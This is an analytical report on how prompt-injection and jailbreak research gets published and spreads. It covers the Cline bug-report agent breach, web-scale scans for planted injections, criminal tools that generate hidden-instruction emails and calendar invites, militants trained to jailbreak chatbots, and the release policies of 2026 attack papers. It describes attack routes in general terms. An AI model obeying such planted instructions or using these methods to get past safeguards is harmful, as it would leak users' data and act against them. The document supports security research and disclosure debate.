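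The case also supports deadlines, but only short ones. Khan's timeline doesn't mention a deadline. If he had given Cline 90 days, the deadline would have been 1 April, and even the 30-day period that Project Zero plans for 2028 would have ended on 31 January, a few days after the attack. Rain Forest Puppy's rule from 2000, which let a finder publish if the vendor didn't answer within five working days, would have allowed publication around 8 January. A vendor working on a difficult fix may deserve months, but one that hasn't replied and could remove the danger by switching an agent off doesn't need that long.

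Khan's post may still have influenced what happened next. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases before 9 February, so the intruder apparently held the token for days without using it. Seeing Cline shut the agent down may have prompted the intruder to use the token before it stopped working. The post also let other attackers learn of the flaw half an hour before Cline acted.

But publication probably reduced the damage overall. Khan advised users not to update the command-line tool until Cline had dealt with the risk, and anyone still following that advice on 17 February avoided the bad release. Cline also replaced its credentials for two marketplaces that distribute its main product, a code editor extension. If Khan had stayed quiet, an intruder with those credentials could have reached far more people than the bad release did with its 4,000 downloads.

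### The Month of AI Bugs

In August 2025, Johann Rehberger published a scheduled series of 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, about flaws in AI tools, mostly agents that write code. The products included ChatGPT, Cursor, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. Judging by the titles in the blog's *Wrap Up*, twelve posts are about agents leaking data, and roughly seven are about an attacker running commands through an agent or taking control of it. The last post demonstrated an "AI virus", the kind of project Calgary's critics had objected to.

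According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), vendors had fixed many of the flaws in the series after receiving private reports. Rehberger also wanted the series to draw attention to vendors who had not responded. Two of the titles announce fixes in Amp, a coding agent, and two others cite entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. His closing list doesn't give the number or dates of the fixes, so we can't tell from it how many vendors acted because they knew publication was coming.

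The 27th post was about Cline and explained how its users could protect their data from theft. Less than four months later, the company gave its bug-report agent the permissions that Khan discovered. That was a different flaw, but Cline had evidently not learned from the public embarrassment to limit what an agent may do or to watch its security inbox.

No known attack on users has a documented link to Rehberger's posts. This absence is hard to interpret because an attack on a coding agent would probably arrive in source code, documentation or a bug report, and few researchers have searched these systematically. Willison (2025) points out in *The Summer of Johann* that the flaws were "classic prompt injection problems". An attacker who had followed the subject since 2022 would already have known the classes of attack, and would have learned from the posts mainly which products were vulnerable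 and how to reach them.

### Prompt injections on the open web

Web pages are the easiest place to check whether attackers have adopted what researchers publish. For *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google's security staff searched monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive, for well-known injection phrases. Each snapshot contained two to three billion pages. Google's Gemini model sorted the matches by purpose, and people checked the results. Matches in the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

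Google gave no counts with that percentage. A 32% rise could mean 50 pages becoming 66 or 5,000 becoming 6,600, which would warrant very different levels of concern. Three months is also a short period for judging a trend.

The attacks were of low quality. Google's staff found few attempts to steal data, and the one they chose as an example was a website author's experiment. Several sites contained instructions for an agent to delete the files on its user's computer, but Google thought these simple attacks were unlikely to work. The staff did not see significant numbers of the data-stealing prompts that researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. This is the most direct evidence available on whether published injections spread, and it is mildly reassuring, though the search might have missed published prompts that attackers had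 reworded.

Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 real injections among 31,206 matches, most of which came from the October 2025 snapshot. The injections followed 363 templates, each a wording that varied only in its details, and 54 of those templates covered 95% of the injections.

Only some of this repetition is copying between strangers. The second most common template appeared on 1,463 pages belonging to two sites, which looks like a site owner using the same text everywhere. The copied text is very basic. In 99% of cases it is simply an order to the model to abandon its task, which is the oldest and best-known form of injection and one that anyone could learn from a level-one description. Only 13 injections were attempts to extract information, and nine of those were requests for the model's hidden instructions.

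Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections themselves, while comments and other messages from visitors accounted for 1.4%. PortSwigger's labs, which teach people to plant injections in comments, may be preparing defenders for an attack that is still rare on public pages, or one that happens mainly behind a login, which these searches couldn't reach.

Khodayari's team also looked up older copies of the pages in the Internet Archive. Where a copy existed, 93% of the pages already contained an injection three months before October 2025, and 66% did a year before. Most of these injections were therefore in place by July, before Rehberger's series began, and can't be a result of it. However, the method starts from pages that still had an injection in October, so it would miss an attack planted in August and removed a week later.

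Two security companies that sell protection from such attacks are more alarmed. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described twelve live cases in March 2026 and concluded that attackers were actively using injections. It also described a scam advertisement for "military glasses" whose page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI reviewer approve it. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported injection of its kind, but knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an ad-checking agent in use. The page's code labelled the attempts by method, as though somebody had worked through a list. If attackers are using published techniques for fraud, this page is the best example on the web so far.

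In April, Mayur Sewani of the security company Forcepoint described ten live cases in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. Sewani takes the templates shared between sites as a sign of organised tools. But Khodayari's team also found repetition among pranks, which suggests instead that people are copying jokes. One of Sewani's own cases is an instruction to write a poem about corn. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

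Both companies list the same website, which tells an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani considers it an attack ready for immediate use. Unit 42 reports that the PayPal account has the same name as a second site carrying the same instruction, which would be a strange way to run a fraud. The instruction may still be dangerous to an agent with a payment card. Adding the two companies' cases together would count this site twice, and someone who writes an instruction to steal may not expect it to work.

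Teaching material produces false matches in these searches. Google found that most of its raw matches were harmless text, much of it in research papers, educational blog posts and security articles. Sewani had the same difficulty, because people explain attacks using the same phrases that identify them. Publishing the text of an injection also puts it where agents can read it. Unit 42 evidently worried about this, since it opens its article by asking AI agents not to follow the commands described there. Writers can avoid both problems by describing an attack without quoting it.

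### Tools for sale

In August 2026, news outlets reported that criminals were building tools for prompt injection. One article, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), draws on research that the email security company Proofpoint published in July, so the article and the research count as one piece of evidence.

Proofpoint's researchers found sellers on closed criminal forums offering programs that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing hidden instructions, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. The calendar version is the most worrying, because some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it. An assistant that summarises the day's meetings could then read the instruction without the user clicking anything.

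Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* calls these methods experimental. The researchers doubted that an agent would process the text in one of the PDF examples as the seller intended. They had not seen criminals use hidden text in email regularly or on a large scale, and they suspect that most criminals have little reason to change while tricking people still works so well. The article doesn't estimate how many customers the sellers have, and their advertisements are poor evidence that the products work.

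The tools resemble what researchers had published. Proofpoint notes that researchers had predicted the use of text in the same colour as its background, and that one of the advertised tools now produces it. The sellers may have read the research, but they may also have thought of the technique themselves, since website owners were hiding text from readers to fool search engines long before AI assistants existed.

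| Evidence | Where the researchers looked | Possible signs of copying | Evidence of real victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Several monthly web snapshots | Few of the data-stealing prompts published in 2025 | None reported |
| Khodayari and colleagues | About half of one web snapshot, plus two services that scan the internet | A few basic templates, used repeatedly | None; up to 8% of test runs followed the text |
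| Unit 42 | Its own detection records | One scam page with methods labelled in its code | No confirmed success against ad reviewers |
| Sewani | Live pages that Forcepoint's systems flagged | Templates shared between sites | None reported |
| Proofpoint | Closed criminal forums | Hidden text that researchers had predicted | None reported |

Other research on the criminal market is mostly about criminals using AI rather than attacking it. Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found that they mainly use it to speed up routine work such as writing phishing messages. Since January 2026, researchers at Sophos have seen more advertisements for people who can help criminals use AI, including prompt engineers. A prompt engineer could presumably learn to write injections, but the advertisements don't show that the buyers want this.

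### What web scans miss

A search of stored web pages can miss attacks that are harder to find. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Google has seen injections on social media and plans to study them separately. Searches for known phrases also miss attacks that use new wording, and those that rely on English phrases miss attacks in other languages.

Some attacks aren't in the stored page. Part of the hidden text on the scam page that Unit 42 found appeared only after the page had loaded in a browser, so software that reads the original source code would miss it. Proofpoint's researchers expect criminals to put injections in advertisements, which load separately from the page and may change with every visit. AI office assistants also spend all day reading emails, attached files and calendar invitations, which never appear on the public web.

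The bug report used to attack Cline had its malicious title for about five minutes and has since disappeared from GitHub. Bargury could recover it only because another archive had recorded it. A monthly snapshot of the web would almost certainly have missed the injection behind the best-documented breach of this kind.

These gaps probably make the web look more harmless than it is. A prankster or a site owner trying to keep AI crawlers away can leave the same text up for years, while a thief has good reason to choose a particular victim and remove the evidence. A scan also counts attempts, not successes, and a successful hijacking may leave only an ordinary-looking answer on the user's screen. The companies that run agents can count successes more easily because they can see what their agents did.

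Researchers could learn more from the archive that Bargury used by searching years of GitHub activity for wording that matches or resembles published injections for coding agents, before and after each publication date. This would miss private projects and attackers who rewrite what they copy. It would still be a better test of whether published attacks spread than another count of pages containing instructions for a chatbot to produce random numbers.

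### Jailbreak training in Boko Haram

In July 2026, reports appeared that militants in Nigeria were being trained to jailbreak AI. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* said that the Islamic State had offered such training since 2023 and had taught Boko Haram commanders to get past AI safeguards. These reports are all based on one study, for which Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members. ASIS International gives the study's title as *"God has helped us, and so will AI"*.

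The interviewees came from both factions of Boko Haram, one of which is allied with the Islamic State. They said they used ordinary commercial chatbots to plan attacks, design explosives, repair weapons and organise supplies. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), they reported getting around safeguards by jailbreaking, deceiving the model about their purpose and using several accounts. According to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, Juelich told AFP that the groups had set up dedicated units and organised training involving foreign trainers.

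This evidence is much stronger than a rumour, but it rests on what former members remember and chose to tell a researcher, and they may have exaggerated how well the chatbots worked. ADF Magazine quotes Juelich as saying that users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". The interviews took place in 2025 and 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), but former members can describe only the models they used before they left.

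The study is about people misusing a chatbot, and the press accounts don't mention anyone hijacking somebody else's agent. They also don't establish where the trainers learned their methods. The trainers may have used published jailbreaks, learned from other militants or kept rewording requests until the chatbot answered. The study is good evidence that an armed group will organise its own lessons when it finds a skill useful, but it doesn't show that public courses supplied the material.

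## How much detail researchers release

Researchers who find a way to hijack an agent have to decide how much of it to publish, with little evidence of what attackers would do with the details. Some release every attack text they wrote. Others report only how often their attacks worked, which warns readers of the danger but gives them no way to check the number.

### Ways to release an attack study

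Suppose a team writes 200 injections, tries them on an email assistant and finds that 60 succeed. The team could publish everything, including the texts, the code and a record of each trial. Anyone could then repeat the study or discover that a scoring mistake had produced half the successes. But attackers would get the same material, and could tell from the trial records which 60 texts work.

The team could publish the same material after a delay, for example once the vendor has had 90 days to respond. Attackers would miss the period when the texts are most likely to work. The delay would also make the results harder for other researchers to check, because the vendor may have changed the model by then. If the attacks no longer worked, nobody could easily tell whether the vendor had fixed the problem or the original result was wrong.

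A redacted paper explains how the attack works but leaves out the text used to carry it out. Readers can follow the argument but can't check the 60 reported successes. An attacker has to write a new text, which may take anywhere from a few minutes to months.

The team could also keep the attacks private and release its test harness, the software that sets up the agent, runs the attacks and scores them. Gray Swan did roughly this after its second contest, though it also released a small sample of attacks. Other researchers can then inspect the scoring and test their own attacks, but they can't confirm the original figure. Attackers can also use the harness to practise without the vendor noticing, though they don't get the 60 texts.

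Finally, the team could share the texts on request. People the team trusts could then replicate the work, but an independent researcher may be turned down, and whoever answers requests may eventually stop. Sharing on request keeps out casual attackers better than determined ones, who can lie about who they are. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a paper on detecting injections that wait for a trigger, combines this option with a delay. Its dataset and attack details stay private until every affected vendor has had time to respond, and vetted researchers can ask for the detector and a tool that generates test cases.

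Researchers often don't explain how they decided what to release. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, since updated to June 2026) audited 54 papers about AI agents that break into computers. Of these, 21 came with public code and another six printed the prompts used in the attacks. Only four restricted access for stated security reasons, and 23 didn't mention whether the code was available. These papers cover attacks by agents rather than attacks on them, but researchers in both areas face much the same decision.

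### GPT-2 and the comparison with software

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt at a staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text. The company worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, so it released the smallest of four versions in February, larger ones in May and August, and the largest after nine months (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). In the meantime, it gave four research organisations early access to study the risks.

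OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse. It found people discussing the idea, but they showed little technical understanding, and the talk had declined by mid-May. This could mean the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never much use to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that skilled groups, such as those working for governments, were hard to observe.

The delay didn't stop other people from building similar models. Two master's students at Brown University published one, partly to show that it could be done, and a student in Munich decided against publishing his after talking to other researchers. By the final release, OpenAI accepted that withholding the largest version could no longer keep it from a motivated group, because the company had already described the model and released smaller versions. Staged releases can also fail through leaks. Stable Diffusion's makers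 first offered the image generator only through a hosted service, but somebody leaked it 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from software security. Critics used the same comparison, and one of the Brown students pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought both sides relied too much on the comparison. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because a programmer can usually write a complete fix within weeks and send it to users over the internet. If no such fix exists, publication may mostly help attackers.

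In 2003, for example, a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Publishing such weaknesses was normal in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible because the only complete remedy was to replace the locks with a system that had no master key.

Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI to resemble locks more than software, which can be fixed with an update. AI misuse often exploits social habits that no update can change, such as trusting a familiar voice on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They left out the other benefits of open science, so they didn't claim that researchers should withhold all such work.

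### Four release statements from 2026

Four papers from 2026 differ in how much detail they release. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues) attacked agents that review proposed code changes. *Voluntary Servitude* (Zendel, Levy and colleagues) used false online reviews to change which business an agent recommends. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw) looked for mistakes in how researchers test agents. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley) tried to jailbreak three chatbots over several messages.

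| Paper | Vendors notified | Released | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isbarov and colleagues | GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Harness and working attacks for all eleven scenarios, after the agreed disclosure period | One proposed attack, which the team declined to build |
| Zendel and colleagues | Makers of every model, browser agent and detector tested | The defence in full and a shortened example of each kind of attack | All attack texts and templates for 90 days or longer, then available to researchers on request |
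| Shaw | None mentioned; the attacks ran on mock tools | Harness and methods | Attack suites and results for each scenario, until the final version of the paper is public |
| Owiredu-Ashley | None | Code, logs, scores and a model trained to write attacks, according to the paper | Successful prompts, which researchers can request |

Isbarov and colleagues defend publication because the weakness isn't obscure, the vulnerable set-ups are public, and maintainers can apply easy countermeasures once they know about them. The claim about countermeasures is mostly right. In their tests, a one-line change stopped three of nine attacks, and the agent still completed all five ordinary tasks. Adding two more measures brought the total to seven attacks stopped, but the agent then failed one of the tasks.

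However, most of the people who need these countermeasures maintain individual projects, and the team had notified only four companies. A September 2026 search of GitHub found about 30,300 files that referred to Anthropic's code-review agent alone. Many of those projects may not be exposed, but nobody could warn all their maintainers privately. Publishing the weakness and the countermeasures was probably the only practical way to reach them.

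Isbarov and colleagues write that the paper describes each attack in enough detail for someone to build a defence without consulting the released files. This weakens the argument that defenders need the attack texts to be published. The texts are still useful to researchers repeating the tests and to maintainers checking a fix, but an attacker can use them too, and can find possible targets with the same search.

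Zendel and colleagues are more careful about notifying vendors. They sent every vendor a defence along with the warning, and they will extend the 90-day embargo for any vendor still working on a fix. They also published the defence immediately. It is an instruction for the agent to look for independent support before rejecting a business over a safety claim, and it reduced the attack's success rate from 68.4% to 3.6%. They tested it only against attackers who hadn't changed their reviews to get around it, and publishing it lets attackers see what they need to get around. Publishing was still the better choice, because keeping the defence private would have left every other developer without it.

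Restricting the attack texts probably hinders attackers less than it appears to. The paper explains how the false reviews work and includes shortened examples, and the attack requires no programming. The restriction affects researchers more, because they need the full set to check the success rates. They must request it through one author's personal email address, which may not be a reliable way to get the texts in five years.

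Shaw withholds the attack suites to avoid "premature exposure", but it is unclear why releasing them with the final version of the paper would be less premature. The attacks ran on mock tools, and Shaw mentions no vendor that is using the time to prepare, so the release would not coincide with any fix.

The delay is especially awkward because the paper itself shows why other people need to see the records. Shaw audited an existing test of agents and found that 39 of its 43 attack texts had never reached the agent. The test also counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted, even for the user's own task. On one set of records, this method gave a success rate of 21.7% when the true rate was 1.2%. Readers of the original test couldn't have noticed these mistakes because its makers had kept only overall percentages. Until Shaw publishes the detailed results,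 readers can inspect the new scoring method but can't fully check the new numbers.

Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts because their exact wording could help attackers, but did not notify any vendor because the general techniques were already known. These reasons are hard to reconcile, because if the exact wording helps attackers more than a general description would, it could also help a vendor train its model to resist the attacks. Some vendors exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, so a report might have achieved nothing, but sending one would have taken little effort.

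The paper also announces the release of a model trained to write jailbreak prompts without refusing. This undermines the decision to withhold a handful of prompts, since anyone running the model could produce more. The withheld prompts would also help other researchers check the experiment, which consisted of only 15 conversations, one for each combination of chatbot and harmful goal. Four of them ended in a jailbreak.

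### "Already public" and "easy to find anyway"

Researchers who say an attack is already public may mean only that people know the class of attack. NIST's tests showed how much a newly written text can add beyond that. The "already public" argument is much stronger when the same text, or one that works equally well, is already easy to find.

Public knowledge of a class of attack is also a poor reason not to notify a vendor. On 4 December 2025, Aikido Security published a post, cited by Isbarov and colleagues, on how outsiders could hijack agents on GitHub. Cline's makers added their vulnerable agent 17 days later. They may not have read the post or realised that it applied to them. A vendor can learn from a private report that its own product has the flaw, which a general article can't show. Isbarov and colleagues sent no separate notice about two attacks because others had reported that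 class publicly. Cline's experience suggests that a notice would still have been worthwhile.

Some researchers justify publishing details by arguing that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this reason because every team could use it, and the information would then come out even if all of them thought it should stay private. They suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That question is useful in a field with shared rules, but less so to a single researcher who knows that others won't follow such rules.

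The claim that attackers could easily find a technique anyway may be true of some attackers and false of others. Shevlane and Dafoe think publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to make it themselves. The most skilled attackers gain little, and the least skilled gain little unless the release includes something ready to run, such as code or a trained model. A new idea is most useful to people who could almost have come up with it themselves.

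If an attack is easy to find, other researchers can write their own version, so publishing the exact text adds less than it would for one that is hard to find. The main remaining benefit of publishing it is that people can check the original experiment. Researchers should still tell the vendor about the attack quickly, because criminals may already have it.

### Redaction when readers have capable models

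Redaction was more effective when readers had to reconstruct the missing text without help. Isbarov and colleagues provide some evidence that a capable model can write new, working versions of an attack. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten new versions of each of two attacks, then tried them all through two routes into the code-review agent. All 20 worked through the route where the originals had worked, and none worked through the other.

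The route evidently mattered far more than the wording in this experiment, so a paper that described the successful route but removed the text would have withheld the less important part. The experiment was small, with one run per version on a single model and set-up. Claude also worked from the original attacks, which a reader of a redacted paper wouldn't have. The result therefore shows that the attacks still work when reworded, but not that a model could reconstruct them.

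In a second case from the same paper, the team asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suggest possible attacks on the agents' set-ups. One suggestion worked in all five runs from the project owner's account but never started when the team tried it as an outsider, because it didn't account for a GitHub rule. The team needed a live test to discover this. Releasing a realistic harness without attacks may therefore help an attacker more than it seems to, especially if the attacker already has a model that can suggest ideas.

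Withholding code may not help much if a paper explains the method fully. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) converts published descriptions of jailbreaks into programs that researchers can run and compare, and warns that this could make misuse easier.

Redaction should work better when an attack depends on unusual text that takes a long search to find. Many winning attacks in Gray Swan's first contest were specific to one model and task, so an attacker with only a general description would have more work to do. Before publishing a redacted paper, researchers could estimate how much work by asking a strong model to reconstruct the attack from it, in a closed test against a practice agent. If the model succeeds within an hour, the redaction would mostly hinder other researchers rather than attackers.

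None of these papers compares people who have a redacted paper with people who have the full version. A useful trial would give both groups the same model and practice agent, and include a third group with no paper. If the third group did just as well, withholding the paper would achieve nothing.

### Does publication still help defenders less?

Shevlane and Dafoe were right that complete fixes would be hard to find. The code-review agents trust certain settings files because a project's owner needs a way to give them instructions, and Isbarov and colleagues point out that removing the trust would remove that feature.

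But defenders of agents have more options than the locksmiths had. A maintainer can change an agent's permissions in minutes, and a developer can add an instruction like the one Zendel and colleagues wrote. Both can prevent many attacks with little effort, though neither is a complete fix. Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about AI research in general. Much of that research concerned fake text and voices, and defending against those would have required changing how people behave.

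Capable models make it riskier to publish an attack, because they help less skilled people use a paper they couldn't have applied alone. Withholding the paper also achieves less, because more people can use a model to discover the attack themselves. It isn't clear which effect is larger, and it probably depends on whether the attack is a simple injection or a method that takes months to develop.

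The difference that Shevlane and Dafoe described between software and AI has narrowed, partly because software has become harder to defend. As Project Zero's new policy reflects, attackers can exploit a flaw soon after its fix comes out, so disclosure gives defenders less of an advantage than it did in 2020.

### What conferences require

Academic conferences increasingly influence these decisions because they can reject a paper over how its authors handle ethics or data. USENIX, an association that runs a leading security conference, required researchers at its 2025 meeting to make their results available or explain why they can't. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2024) also introduced ethics guidelines and an extra page to discuss them.

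For 2026, USENIX made acceptance conditional on a check that the promised code and data were available. Researchers who wanted to withhold something had to convince the reviewers, and the organisers named exploits for unfixed flaws as one possible exception. The organisers recommended keeping sensitive files in a permanent archive where the researchers approve each request, and required everything else to be public. Such an archive would suit the attack texts from *Voluntary Servitude* better than a personal email address. The USENIX call for papers also required researchers to attest that their plans after publication were ethical.

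The ACM's CCS, another major security conference, adopted USENIX's ethics policy for 2026, according to the CCS paper template. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences and found that all reserved the right to reject papers that failed to comply. Only USENIX unconditionally required researchers to describe how they would reduce harm or list the harms that remained, and none of the six required every paper to discuss misuse.

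Researchers can satisfy many of these rules without protecting anybody. In Happe and Cito's audit, 57% of the papers acknowledged that their agents could be misused, but only 15% reported a concrete measure to prevent it. Most precautions protected the researchers' own laboratory. In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the model's developer. Most of the papers predate the 2026 rules, but Happe and Cito expect the gap to continue because the rules mainly call for researchers to write about harm. They want conferences to ask explicitly what a team disclosed and how defenders can protect themselves.

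USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional for its 2027 conference, though it strongly encourages including one. The appendix on sharing data and code is still compulsory. Researchers who keep an attack private must therefore explain why in writing, while those who publish one might not have to justify it. Reviewers can still ask for a discussion of ethics or reject a paper on ethical grounds.

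Under the 2027 rules, researchers may cite "adversarial risk" as a reason to keep material from the public, but they should show it to reviewers in confidence if at all possible. Reviewers could then catch some of the mistakes that Shaw found without the attacks becoming public. They would need to examine the material closely, since a test can produce a believable percentage even if most of its attacks were never delivered.

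## Restricting who may learn: laws, vetting and model safeguards

Governments and AI companies have tried to limit who can learn how to carry out attacks. Some laws make it a crime to pass on attack tools. Vetting schemes check people's identities before giving them access to a course or a model, and safeguards in AI models block certain requests from everyone else. All of these measures also stop some people who only want to defend systems, so the dispute is over whether they stop enough criminals to justify this.

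### Germany's law on hacking tools

Germany added section 202c to its criminal code in 2007. The text, which Partei des Fortschritts' *Positionspapier* (2024) quotes, covers anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing passwords, or programs whose purpose is to commit such an offence. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. The section has no exemption for teaching or research, but in 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court read it narrowly, excluding tools with both lawful and unlawful uses.

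Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, a paper for Germany's informatics society, that researchers still can't learn to use such tools without drifting into illegality. They note that the editor-in-chief of the computing magazine iX reported himself to the authorities in 2008. But German universities evidently kept teaching attack techniques. Mink ran attack exercises at Mannheim and Aachen the year after the law came in, and students at Darmstadt were still looking for real flaws in 2024. People learning alone have more reason to worry because they don't have a university's lawyers.

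The better-documented harm comes from section 202a, which forbids bypassing a protection to reach data without permission. It doesn't require intent to do damage, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be confessing to a crime. In the best-known case, a programmer found unencrypted passwords in Modern Solution's software, and a court in Aachen still counted the passwords as a special protection. Petersen and colleagues put the conviction under section 202c, but heise online's *CCC* puts it under 202a, which fits the court's reasoning better. The case is therefore weak evidence about section 202c's ban on tools.

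It did frighten people. According to Petersen and colleagues, volunteers now often report flaws through the federal cyber-security agency or the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, and these intermediaries receive more reports than they can comfortably handle. In 2021 the club announced that it would stop reporting flaws to the CDU, a political party. Asking companies for permission first often fails too. In one attempt that Petersen and colleagues cite, only 15% of the companies a researcher contacted replied.

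A draft law from the justice ministry, BMJ (2024), aimed to separate security research clearly from crime and to raise the penalties for serious attacks. It left section 202c unchanged. The minister, Marco Buschmann, reasoned that once the law permitted ethical hacking, ethical hackers would no longer be preparing a crime. The Chaos Computer Club thought this wasn't enough. The Bundestag never passed the draft, and the ministry later told heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* that it was examining the matter but couldn't give a timetable. In August 2026 Petersen and colleagues were still asking for the reform that the governing parties had promised. They want prosecutors to have to prove intent to cause harm, and they want the law to punish using a tool for crime, not making or sharing it.

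Other countries have already written exemptions. Poland exempts people who act solely to secure a system. Belgium requires researchers to report promptly to its cyber-security centre, intend no harm and do no more than necessary. Portugal has similar conditions and also rules out a financial motive, which could exclude bug bounty hunters if read literally.

### Supplying an "article" in Britain

The British equivalent, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, makes it a crime to make or supply an "article" intending someone to use it for an offence such as unauthorised access. It is also a crime to supply one believing that such use is likely, or to obtain one for that purpose. An article includes "any program or data held in electronic form", which makes the British law broader in one respect that matters for AI agents. The penalty is up to two years in prison, and the section has no exemption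 for teachers or researchers.

A prompt injection is text, so it seems to fall under the British definition if someone stores it on a computer. It is much harder to call it a "computer program", as the German definition requires. In Britain, a teacher's guilt would then depend on their state of mind. A lecturer who gives a class an injection for a practice agent presumably doesn't believe that a crime is likely. Someone who posts an injection for a popular email assistant on a criminal forum would have trouble arguing the same. A blogger with 50,000 readers is a less clear case, because they may think each reader is honest but still suspect that at least one isn't.

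The government promised in December 2025 to give researchers a legal defence, and announced changes to the act in May 2026. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*, citing people briefed on the plans, reported that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems. A researcher who found a possible flaw would have to stop there and could not check whether it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, and about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000 hold that accreditation.

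A defence limited to scanning wouldn't help anyone charged with supplying a tool, and the accreditation rule would exclude students, hobbyists and most bug hunters. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, warned that rules like this "criminalise the individual, not the act". The government reportedly fears that a broader defence would give criminals legal cover. In *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform*, the CyberUp Campaign says it expects the change to come in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

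Campaigners tend to think that other countries protect researchers better than their own does. A British briefing that *Policy Pulse* summarised in May 2026 lists Germany among the countries that already protect researchers, which Petersen and colleagues would probably dispute.

### China's publication rules and export controls

Chinese rules that took effect in September 2021 forbid publishing a flaw in a network product before its maker offers a fix, unless the authorities approve. They also forbid publishing tools made specifically to exploit flaws, and giving details of unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The rules make no general exception for research. The maker must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it.

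In December 2021, within months of the rule taking effect, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about Log4Shell. One of the company's engineers had followed ordinary coordinated disclosure by reporting the vulnerability to the software's maintainers. For prompt injection, the Chinese rule could leave users without a warning indefinitely.

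Export controls restrict where a tool can be sent. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export rules, added systems for building and operating "intrusion software" to its control list. The change was aimed at companies selling spyware to governments. When the United States proposed its own version in 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a foreign vendor about a flaw in its own product. In 2017 the members agreed to exempt technology exchanged for reporting flaws and responding to attacks, and the American rules that followed in 2022 kept similar exceptions. The controls also exclude information that is already public, so anyone may put a free course on the web, although a company may need a licence to sell a private attack tool to a foreign police force.

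The US restrictions on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were also export controls, but on a model rather than an attack tool. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that a set of US organisations regained access to the earlier Mythos 5 once the government lifted the controls. Restricting the model restricts everything a user might ask it to write, lawful or not, so this measure is far less targeted than the one researchers fought over in 2015.

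### Testing an AI system in good faith

Most legal protection for security researchers predates AI agents. In the United States, a Justice Department policy of May 2022 directs federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. *Policy Pulse* notes that it was still in force in May 2026 but doesn't bind courts, companies that sue, or the states. Campaigners also want research on whether AI is trustworthy to be exempt from the copyright rule against bypassing digital locks. The next round of exemptions opens in October 2027.

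It is unclear how laws on unauthorised access apply to AI agents. A tester might hide an instruction in their own mailbox that makes their assistant send their data to a second account they control. The test reaches nobody else's information, but the assistant runs on a company's computers, under terms of use that may forbid the test. It is also unclear whether persuading a model to ignore its instructions counts as overcoming a protection under section 202a. After the Modern Solution case, a German tester would be unwise to assume that a weak barrier doesn't count as protection.

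Permission from the vendor removes most of this doubt. In spring 2026, OpenAI opened a bug bounty for safety problems that don't qualify as ordinary vulnerabilities, including injections by third parties and forbidden actions by its agents. It pays up to $20,000, according to another issue of *Policy Pulse*. But a vendor's permission covers only its own products, and some bounties require participants to keep quiet about what they find. Learners without permission are safest attacking practice agents, which is a good argument for having plenty of them.

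### Who gets through the checks

Anthropic now has the most detailed vetting scheme. Its *Cyber Verification Program* describes three tiers of access, each relaxing the safeguards on the company's models a little further.

| Tier | What it permits | Who may apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan |
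| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Organisations only, up to 75 users |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of systems such as power grids and bank transfer networks | Organisations only, up to 25 users, after a review with the US government |

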